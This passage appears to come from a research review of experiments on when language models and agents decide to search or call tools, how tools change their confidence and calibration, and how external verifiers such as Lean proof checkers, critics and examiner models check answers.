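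On the three datasets whose questions need only one fact, using the best uncertainty scores to decide when to search worked about as well as the best published systems or slightly better (51.2% against 49.6% on Natural Questions, for example). The published systems did better on questions that required combining several facts, most clearly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where they reached 45.6% against 38.4%. But they could search several times per question. One of them, IRCoT, keeps searching until its reasoning produces an answer, and it scored 45.4%. The lead therefore probably came from searching more rather than from choosing better when to search.

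The uncertainty methods called the language model at most twice per question, while Rowen, which compares answers across languages or models, made between 29 and 80 calls. The maximum of two excludes the extra samples that some scores need. Marina and colleagues estimated that one sampling-based score took about four times as much computation as one based on token entropy.

DRAGIN was the most accurate published system on TriviaQA, with 66.6% of answers right. But its trigger had an AUROC of only 0.52 for predicting whether Llama would be right from memory, while the leading uncertainty scores had 0.71 to 0.74. DRAGIN searches about twice per question and rewrites its queries as it goes, so it can answer well without identifying which questions need a search. Its trigger responds to individual uncertain words, so it may also be good at choosing when to search within an answer, which this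 AUROC doesn't measure.

The uncertainty methods were less reliable on unfamiliar questions. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, the accuracy of the final answers usually fell by less than 4%, but the predictions of what Llama knew often got much worse, and the systems tended to search more.

### Triggers that only read the question

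Marina and colleagues replaced the model's uncertainty with 27 features in seven groups. The features included the Wikipedia page views of the people and things in the question, how often their names occur in a large text collection, and the type of question. Software can look up most of the features without running the language model. On every dataset, at least one group of features roughly matched the uncertainty scores the team compared them with.

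The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the popularity trigger, the number in parentheses is the share of questions that triggered a search. The uncertainty column uses whichever of the 27 uncertainty scores did best on each dataset.

| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Popularity trigger | Best uncertainty score | Perfect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 (92%) | 51.2 | 60.8 |
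| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 (100%) | 31.8 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 (15%) | 66.2 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 35.6 (84%) | 38.4 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 (94%) | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 (96%) | 10.4 | 16.4 |

The popularity trigger searched on nearly every question in most datasets, but rarely on TriviaQA, where searching did more harm than good. It seems to have learned mainly which fixed rule suited each dataset, and it never beat the better fixed rule by more than one question in 500.

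The uncertainty scores didn't do much better. On Natural Questions, the best one beat always searching by 1.6 points, about 14% of the possible 11.2-point gain. That is eight questions out of a possible 56, and some of the gain could be luck because there were 27 scores to pick from. The features "match" the uncertainty scores largely because neither improves much on a fixed rule.

One of the supposedly external features, "knowledgability", is also a form of self-assessment. Marina and colleagues had Llama rate its own knowledge from 0 to 100 and stored the ratings for later use. Knowledgability was the only feature that matched the best uncertainty score on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Another feature, the relevance of the retrieved text, can't save any searches because the system has to search before it can compute it.

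Marina and colleagues conclude that external features and uncertainty are closer to substitutes than complements, but the differences they measured are too small to settle whether the model's uncertainty adds anything. Adding uncertainty scores to the external features other than popularity and frequency raised accuracy on all six datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Adding them to the full set of external features raised accuracy on four datasets and lowered it on two. Each of these differences amounts to a handful of questions.

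### Matching the number of searches

In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 500 questions from each of the same six datasets. Each model gave a provisional answer with a stated confidence, and software ran a search if the confidence was below a threshold. Such a trigger can raise accuracy just by searching more often, so they added a control that ran searches for the same number of questions, chosen arbitrarily, to isolate the effect of choosing the right questions.

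| Policy | Average score for overlap with the right answer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 |
| Always search | 0.467 |
| Same number of searches, chosen arbitrarily | 0.459 |
| Search when stated confidence is low | 0.483 |

Using the model's confidence to decide when to search beat the arbitrary choice in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The models' confidence was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.43 to 0.53, but the decision to search depends only on which answers fall below the confidence threshold.

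But better choices about when to search can't explain the whole gain. On Natural Questions, GPT-5.5 searched on 98.8% of questions and still beat always searching by 0.034. Skipping the other 1.2% could have added at most 0.012. The rest must have come from something else, such as differences in prompts or random variation between runs. The comparison with the matched control has the same problem, because the control recombined answers from the "always" and "never" runs instead of repeating the two-step procedure with arbitrary choices.

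A separate measurement avoids this problem. Sah and colleagues checked whether low confidence predicted which questions scored higher in the "always" run than in the "never" run. It did, with an AUROC of 0.63, so confidence carries some information about where a search will help. When the models used confidence to decide whether to search, they read 20.4% fewer passages, but asking for the provisional answer raised total token use by 28.2% over always searching.

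Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, explain when such a signal can pay off. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of questions that searching turns from wrong to right, and $\rho^-$ the share it turns from right to wrong. A perfect trigger is right whenever either answer is right, so it beats always searching by $\rho^-$ and never searching by $\rho^+$. If the system can afford to search for every question, the most that any trigger can add to the better fixed rule is

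$$\min(\rho^+, \rho^-).$$

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, reading five passages from a small pool that usually contained the answer corrected 33.7% of answers and made 3.7% wrong. Even a perfect trigger, which would skip every harmful search, could score only 3.7 points higher than always searching. When the passages came from an index of 3.5 million, searching corrected 14.7% of answers and made 13.2% wrong, so a perfect trigger could gain 13.2 points. A trigger based on token probabilities gained about 5.

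Confidence also helped when searches were limited to an average of half a passage per question, beating the best simple policy in all seven of Dong and colleagues' settings by 1.0 to 7.5 points. It was much less useful for deciding how many passages to read. Its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.74 for predicting whether a first passage would help or harm, but only 0.44 to 0.58 for predicting whether going from one passage to five would. In two settings, the search system's relevance scores were better predictors of the effect of adding those extra passages.

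Checking confidence takes time too. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, answering from memory took 107 milliseconds, while searching and answering from one passage took 132 to 146. A system that checks its confidence first therefore saves time only if it skips most searches.

### Overuse and underuse in agents

In the experiments described so far, software decided when to search. Agents usually decide for themselves, and they tend to decide poorly. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 people and things mentioned in real chats, and scored how factual the descriptions were. The table shows results for three of the models, with the share of questions on which each model searched in parentheses.

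| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but often on the wrong questions. Mistral never searched. The hindsight column overstates what good judgment could achieve, because it uses the better of two attempts and so includes some luck.

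Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the hidden states of the six open models. These classifiers were generally better than the model's own reports at predicting whether it needed help. Classifiers trained to predict whether a search would help were unreliable, probably because the benefit also depends on what the search returns.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report an even larger gap between what models represent and what they do. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, yet probes of six models' hidden states predicted, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, whether the models needed a tool. When the team used the probe to start each reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. But the hard tasks included trillion-scale arithmetic and facts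 about invented entities, so the probes may have detected signs of difficulty in the question rather than the limits of a particular model.

Models also overuse tools other than search. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models tools for school mathematics. The models averaged 0.53 calls on problems they usually solved unaided and 0.58 on the others. With tools, accuracy fell from 93% to 86% on the easier problems and rose from 16% to 46% on the harder ones. Part of each change is expected because the team sorted the problems by the same unaided scores. The team attributes some of the overuse to training that rewards only the final answer, during which tool calls rose by up to 65%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer right answers with fewer calls reduced its tool use by 82.8% and slightly improved its accuracy.

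Some questions are unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Search raised accuracy on the answerable ones from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

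Other results show models deciding more sensibly when to search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested models with built-in search on facts from before their training ended. The latest version of the paper reports runs from August 2026. With search switched off, GPT-5-mini got 52.3% of the questions right. With search available, it got 94.3% right of the questions it chose to answer from memory. It must have been good at picking which questions it could answer without searching, though it could have relied on its own confidence or on how familiar the question looked.

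### Whether cheap search settles the matter

If searches took no time or money and never turned a right answer into a wrong one, a system could search every time and ignore its own uncertainty. For simple factual questions, good search tools come close to this. In Kale's tests, built-in search raised GPT-5's accuracy on older facts from 75.5% to 90.7%.

A model that searches more often can still write poor queries or use the results badly. On facts that had changed since training, GPT-5 scored 71.4% with its built-in search and 90.9% with an external Google search pipeline. Kale attributes most of the failures to poor queries and poor choice of sources. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) finds that leading models have the most trouble reasoning past distracting material after they have retrieved it.

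Deciding when to search is harder when the request doesn't indicate that there is anything to check. Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, died in March 2026. An agent with a search engine can easily find this out if someone asks whether Hoare is alive. But a user might instead ask which veteran British computer scientists to invite to write a foreword. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) compared these two kinds of request for eight frontier models. Even at high reasoning effort, the models' accuracy with their own search tools was typically 27.5 points lower on the indirect requests about people who had died.

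Part of the problem was that models sometimes didn't search at all. In tests with a shared search tool, Claude Opus 4.7 made no search for 23% of these requests at high effort. GPT-5.4 made none for 58.5% at low effort. At high effort, it ran searches for 97.5% of the requests and did better than every other model. Agents also searched for other things without checking whether the person was still alive. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, failure to check accounted for more than three-quarters of the errors about deaths.

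A model's uncertainty would give little warning of these errors because they are consistent, like the Saskatoon one. Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect request only if the model, with search switched off, recommended the now-unavailable person every time.

The models did better when someone had left office than when someone had died, typically by 15 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to check officeholders because offices change hands routinely. Telling an agent to confirm that everyone it recommends is still alive could similarly improve results for deaths.

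## Experiments on how tools change confidence

A search engine can correct some of a model's errors but leave it overconfident in the rest. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a model's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. That confidence rose when the model had a search engine and fell when it had a code interpreter, which runs the model's code and returns the output.

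The experiment tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, in three conditions: first answering from memory, then with a tool and instructions for using it, and then with the tool after reinforcement learning on how to use it. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions, with its accuracy on the whole dataset in parentheses.

| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | With the tool, after training |
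|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

The largest shifts in confidence reflect both the tool and the training. On Natural Questions, for example, access to search accounts for only about a third of the rise. The model was also far too confident in every condition, averaging at least 85% confidence on answers that were all wrong.

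Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When code fails, the interpreter returns an error message, which clearly signals a problem. A search engine returns pages for almost any query, and the model may treat a page as evidence because it shares words with the question. Searching may itself make the model more confident. An interpreter is only a partial check, because code can run without errors and still give a wrong answer.

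The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the type of question along with the tool. The model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, where its confidence started at 0.97 and had little room to rise. Lower average confidence on wrong answers also doesn't make a model well calibrated. After training, the code interpreter agent had an expected calibration error of 0.69 on AIME 2024, almost the same as the search agent's 0.70 on HotpotQA.

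### Training search agents to state their confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a reward for accurate confidence. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the agent states confidence *q*, the expected reward is

$$p\,\bigl[1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)\bigr]-(1-p)\,\beta_2 q^2.$$

When the two weights are equal, the agent earns most by stating *q* = *p*. A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one never more than 0, so the agent has a strong incentive to try. The Brier reward that Damani and colleagues used gives a weaker incentive on hard questions. When the agent has a 10% chance of being right, trying and stating 10% confidence earns on average only 0.01 more than giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the new reward, the difference is at least 0.1. This may explain why the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified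 fell from 34.8% to 21.2% with the Brier reward but rose to 36.6% with the new one.

The new reward lowered ECE by up to 68%, from 0.61 to 0.19 for the same agent on SimpleQA Verified. It raised AUROC by up to 17%, from 0.60 to 0.70 on Natural Questions. External recalibration might have achieved much of the reduction in ECE. The team compared the method with temperature scaling, but fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to graded answers.

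The gain in AUROC is better evidence of internal skill, because rescaling the old confidence scores would leave their ranking almost unchanged. The agents used the same search tool before and after training, so the model itself must have become better at judging its answers. A separate predictor trained on the same graded answers might have done as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

A better tool also improved calibration. When the team replaced a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with live web search, the original agent's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 35% to 76%, and its ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.21. These figures are consistent with the agent being about 97% confident on average with either source. Its calibration improved because more of its answers were right, and would presumably worsen again if the search engine got worse.

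### Where search helps

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a much larger benefit from search. Models had to guess the confidence level (low, medium, high or very high) that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had assigned to each of 300 sentences from its reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right without search and 89.3% with it, while three people with no climate science expertise got 36.2%.

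Longer reasoning didn't bring a similar gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a short reasoning budget and fell to 35.7% with a budget of 768 tokens, and more reasoning tended to make the model overconfident. However, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models became better calibrated as they reasoned, mainly by exploring alternatives and backtracking.

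The climate task tests whether a model can report experts' confidence, which is different from judging its own answers. IPCC reports print each confidence label in parentheses after the sentence, so the search may have found the labels. If so, search supplied well-founded uncertainty because scientists had already assessed it and written it down.

Forecasting removes that shortcut, because nobody has published the outcome yet. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The models made forecasts at five points between each market's opening and its close, with and without search. They couldn't see the market's prices, and the search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date. The score compares a model's Brier score with that of the market price:

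$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\text{Brier score of the model}}{\text{Brier score of the market}}$$

A skill of 0 means that the model did as well as the market, and a negative value means that it did worse.

| Category | Models that search helped | Average change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Finance | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
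| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

Search improved every model's overall score. But in politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (a skill of −0.005) and did much worse with search (−0.484). Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages contain more of the relevant information in some categories than in others. Each category had only 30 markets and they report no confidence intervals, so the small average declines in politics and science could be due to chance. The score also combines calibration with discrimination, so it is unclear which of them changed.

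Search can also make numerical estimates worse. In a small test from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), search raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini Pro. GPT-5.2's errors appeared to shrink, but the change wasn't statistically significant. So an agent that becomes more confident just because it has searched would sometimes be more confident in a worse answer.

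### Missing and misleading evidence

A well-calibrated agent should become less sure when its sources conflict. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested this with artificial collections of web pages in which the top search result could be false. A single false result sharply reduced every model's accuracy and made calibration much worse. The agents could have searched further, but GPT-5 made only slightly more tool calls when the top result was false (an average of 6.61, compared with 6.45 otherwise). In one case, GPT-4o confidently cited invented technical standards from the false page, although no other source supported them.

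Lin and colleagues' point that introspection can't estimate a tool's reliability applies here. A model's weights contain no record of how often a particular search engine will rank a false page first, and a false page may look just like a true one. The agent could compare the page with a second source, or developers could keep a record of the engine's errors. Self-monitoring might help the agent decide when a second source is worth consulting, but it can't replace that source.

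Models often answer even when the evidence they need is missing. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, access to search made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave models only part of the legal text they needed, so the right response was to abstain. One model that adapted its behavior to the available text abstained on 54.4% of the questions. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice clinical questions and added the option "insufficient information". Even the better models chose that option less than 40% of the time.

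Altered evidence is harder to detect. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in passages with a plausible wrong one. Instructing small models to abstain didn't solve the problem. Two of the five methods it tested also had the model answer without the passages, as a comparison. This uses the model's own knowledge to check the tool, so it can expose an altered passage only if the model already knows the right answer.

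*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) treats such errors as a failure of control, in which a model answers despite internal signs that the question can't be answered. In evaluations it cites, even frontier models failed to abstain reliably, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning dependably fixed this. If the signs are there, an external layer might read them and stop the answer. Software can also check the evidence separately. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), for instance, a language model judges whether the retrieved documents are enough to infer an answer.

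### Why calibrated steps need not make a calibrated task

An agent usually takes many steps, and a user wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. Suppose an agent has to find a customer's account and then issue a refund, and each step succeeds 80% of the time. If the agent states 80% confidence in each step, both estimates are calibrated. Multiplying them gives a 64% chance that both steps succeed. This is correct only if the errors are independent.

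If the agent fails at both steps whenever it misreads the customer's name, and otherwise succeeds at both, the task succeeds 80% of the time. If the two errors never occur in the same run, it succeeds only 60% of the time. The step confidences are the same in each case. Lin and colleagues give the general formula for two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes:

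$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In their example, a task has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Multiplying these gives 25%, but the task could succeed 50% of the time if the steps always succeed or fail together, or never if one succeeds only when the other fails. These calculations assume that one failed step ruins the task, which isn't true of an agent that can notice a mistake and try again.

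Lin and colleagues found correlated errors in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent had up to 50 steps to complete a task. They counted a step as correct if a planning program showed that it didn't move the agent further from its goal. Based on Qwen3.5-9B's success rate at each step, 49% of its runs would have had no wrong step in the first 20 if errors had been independent. The actual figure was 62% because errors were concentrated in some runs.

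At every step, the agents also estimated their chance of completing the task. Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B's were 30 points too high early on and 83 points too high at the end. By then, most of the runs still going would fail, and the agents hadn't lowered their estimates enough. Yet both agents were underconfident about individual steps, so lowering all their confidence scores would have made the step estimates worse.

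Lin and colleagues compared these estimates with a formula that used only the number of steps taken so far. They fitted the formula to the outcomes of other runs. The table also includes a test on 300 HotpotQA questions, in which the agent could take at most six steps.

| Task and model | AUROC, agent's estimate | AUROC, step count | ECE, agent's estimate | ECE, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
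| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The step count worked well on ALFWorld because successful runs tended to finish early, while failed runs often continued until the limit. Llama's estimates tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Recalibration brought ECE close to zero for both ALFWorld agents, but their estimates still ranked runs much worse than the step count did.

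The result doesn't hold for every agent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same HotpotQA questions, its estimates ranked runs better than the step count, which did no better than guessing. But the estimates were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.25. Gemini was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B, although it succeeded on more of the questions (72% compared with 66%).

Confidence in individual actions gave little warning of mistakes either. In the Qwen3.5-9B runs that contained a wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through on average, and the agent's mean confidence in that action was 86%. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, measured by the length of the remaining plan. Only 10% of them succeeded.

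### Predicting success from the whole run

An outside predictor can use much more than the step count. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) summarizes a run by the last, average or lowest of its step confidences. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) use a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which describes each run with 48 numbers, including how much token probabilities vary within a step, how they change between steps and how many steps the agent took. A simple statistical model, trained on graded runs, turns these numbers into a probability of success.

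The table compares HTC with agents' own stated confidence. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from many fields.

| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

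On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC almost eliminated the calibration error but only slightly improved the ranking of the runs. A user would learn that the agent usually fails but would learn little about which answers to trust.

HTC transferred better to some tasks than to others. A version trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that test, but its ECE was 0.50 instead of 0.03. Recalibrating with some new graded runs could fix this kind of error. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven datasets and applied it to GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. It was slightly better calibrated than a version trained on GAIA, with an ECE of 0.12 against 0.14, but it ranked runs less well, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.69.

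HTC is an external layer, but most of its information comes from the agent's own token probabilities. Its success therefore shows that outside software can get a better estimate from the model's uncertainty than the agent states in words, not that a system can ignore that uncertainty.

Hidden states may contain even more information. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared HTC with a probe that averages an agent's hidden states at the end of each action. The tests covered three models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, with at most ten turns. The probe had the higher AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by 0.03 to 0.14. For the largest model on SQL tasks, it scored 0.84 and HTC scored 0.74. In the ninth, HTC beat the probe, but a second method, which tracks how hidden states change during a run,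 beat both.

These results favor systems that can read a model's internal states, but they don't show that the states contain privileged knowledge. Hidden states also represent the task and the tool's replies, so the probe may have learned to recognize hard tasks or signs of failure that anyone reading the transcript could see. Mammen and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a second model that read the same transcript.

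## Experiments with external verifiers

Token probabilities and hidden states are evidence about the model that wrote an answer, while a verifier examines the answer itself. Verifiers vary widely in how much their approval establishes. A proof checker can determine whether a formal proof is valid, and a test suite can determine whether a program works on the inputs it contains. Other checks are weaker. A source that supports a claim can be wrong, a second model can misjudge the answer, and repeated sampling shows only whether the first model would give the same answer again.

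### Proofs that need no confidence

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

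Lean is a language for writing proofs. A small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. The kernel's only input is the proof, so its verdict is the same whether the model gave the proof a 5% or a 99% chance of being valid. A model that couldn't tell which of its attempts were valid could keep producing them until one passed, and a user could trust that one almost completely. Self-knowledge might save time by leading the model to drop hopeless attempts early, but it wouldn't change how much anyone should trust a proof that passed.

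Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, believed the proof without yet understanding it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had already gone through it. In October, OpenAI released a certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that no human seemed to have understood it yet. On 20 November, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in 17.4 million lines of Lean, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while researchers had retracted several without one.

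A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. For example, a function might be meant to return the larger of two numbers but always return the second. It will pass every test in which the second number is larger.

### What the checker leaves open

A valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this by deliberately misstating the Goldbach conjecture. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equation with a condition that used this subtraction, which let 3 + 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 up, including 20. The proof passed all six kernel checks.

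Someone has to read the Lean statement, which can take a minute or a very long time. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem examined in Asher's *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026) is four lines long. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups. The post also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

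A certificate may also fail to cover the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. If so, the certificate supports the formal theorem but not the prose. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result describes the worst case, and a mathematician can still read a short statement, such as four lines about Fermat. But the kernel can't detect a mistranslation, so a model that could report doubts about its own translation would be useful even when a formal verifier is available.

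### Models that propose and critics that check

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued for using outside critics to ensure that plans are correct. In their design, a language model proposes a plan, a set of critics tests it, and the model uses their objections to try again. If the critics are sound, they reject every bad plan, but the system succeeds only if the model eventually proposes a good one.

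They supported this with poor results from the models of the time. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus did better on Blocksworld, in which a planner stacks blocks in a given arrangement. It solved 356 of 600 problems without being shown a worked example. But when the team disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, Claude 3 Opus solved none of 600.

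GPT-4 did worse on graph coloring problems, in which connected points need different colors, when it criticized its own attempts. It was as bad at checking solutions as at finding them. It rejected correct colorings and ended with wrong ones.

Stronger models have overturned the claim that language models can't reason. A system that proves an 18-year-old conjecture is doing more than retrieving plans that resemble old ones, which is what Kambhampati and colleagues suspected of GPT-4. A 2026 experiment described below shows that self-criticism has also become somewhat informative. The proposed division of labor, in which models generate candidates and a sound critic accepts or rejects them, has held up much better. It produced the mathematical results of 2026, and models now help build the critics too.

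### Checking against sources

Most answers can't be verified with a proof checker, so the next best option is to check them against a source. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, looked for evidence with a search engine or ran code, criticized the answer, and revised it up to three times. The table shows the percentage of questions that the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023 answered correctly.

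| Questions | Tool | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool | With the tool, revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | Search | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA | Search | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| GSM8K | Code | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP | Code | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| TabMWP | Code | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

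Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial for reliable self-correction. Their results on factual questions support this, since most of the gain came from search. In mathematics, however, most of ChatGPT's improvement came without running any code.

For the last column, the experimenters used the answer key to protect right answers from revision. This raised the AmbigNQ score by 7.6 points, so the ordinary procedure had changed roughly 38 of the 500 answers from right to wrong. A good confidence signal, from inside or outside the model, could have prevented some of these changes by indicating when the critic should leave an answer alone.

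Search tools and models have improved greatly since 2023, but evidence for unaided self-correction has been slower to appear. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) still states, citing work from 2024, that nobody has reliably demonstrated it on general tasks from prompts alone.

For longer answers, a checker can split the text into separate claims and look up each one, as FActScore (2023) does. Even a good checker can leave errors in a long answer. Suppose an answer contains 18 true claims and 2 false ones, and the checker approves 95% of true claims and catches 80% of false ones. On average it will flag about one true claim, and if its errors are independent, it has only a 64% chance of catching both false ones. It also needs about 20 searches and 20 judgments for this answer. A small checker like the one Chen and colleagues tested needs little computation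 for the judgments, but it still has to run the searches.

The checker's explanations can also mislead the people who read them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite a 2024 experiment in which a language model's explanations sped up human fact-checkers but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

### A second model as examiner

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested whether one model can examine another without sources or an answer key. The first model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The second, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover must defend that claim and may change its answer. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

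The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. In a stricter version, the verifier was instructed to challenge by default. The last row shows an alternative method that samples eight answers from Sonnet and reports an answer only if all eight agree.

| Method | Questions reported | Right among those reported | Right among the rest | Model calls per question |
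|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet plays both roles in one reply | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 1 |
| Haiku examines Sonnet | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | about 3 |
| Haiku examines Sonnet, stricter | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | about 6 |
| Eight samples agree | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 8 |

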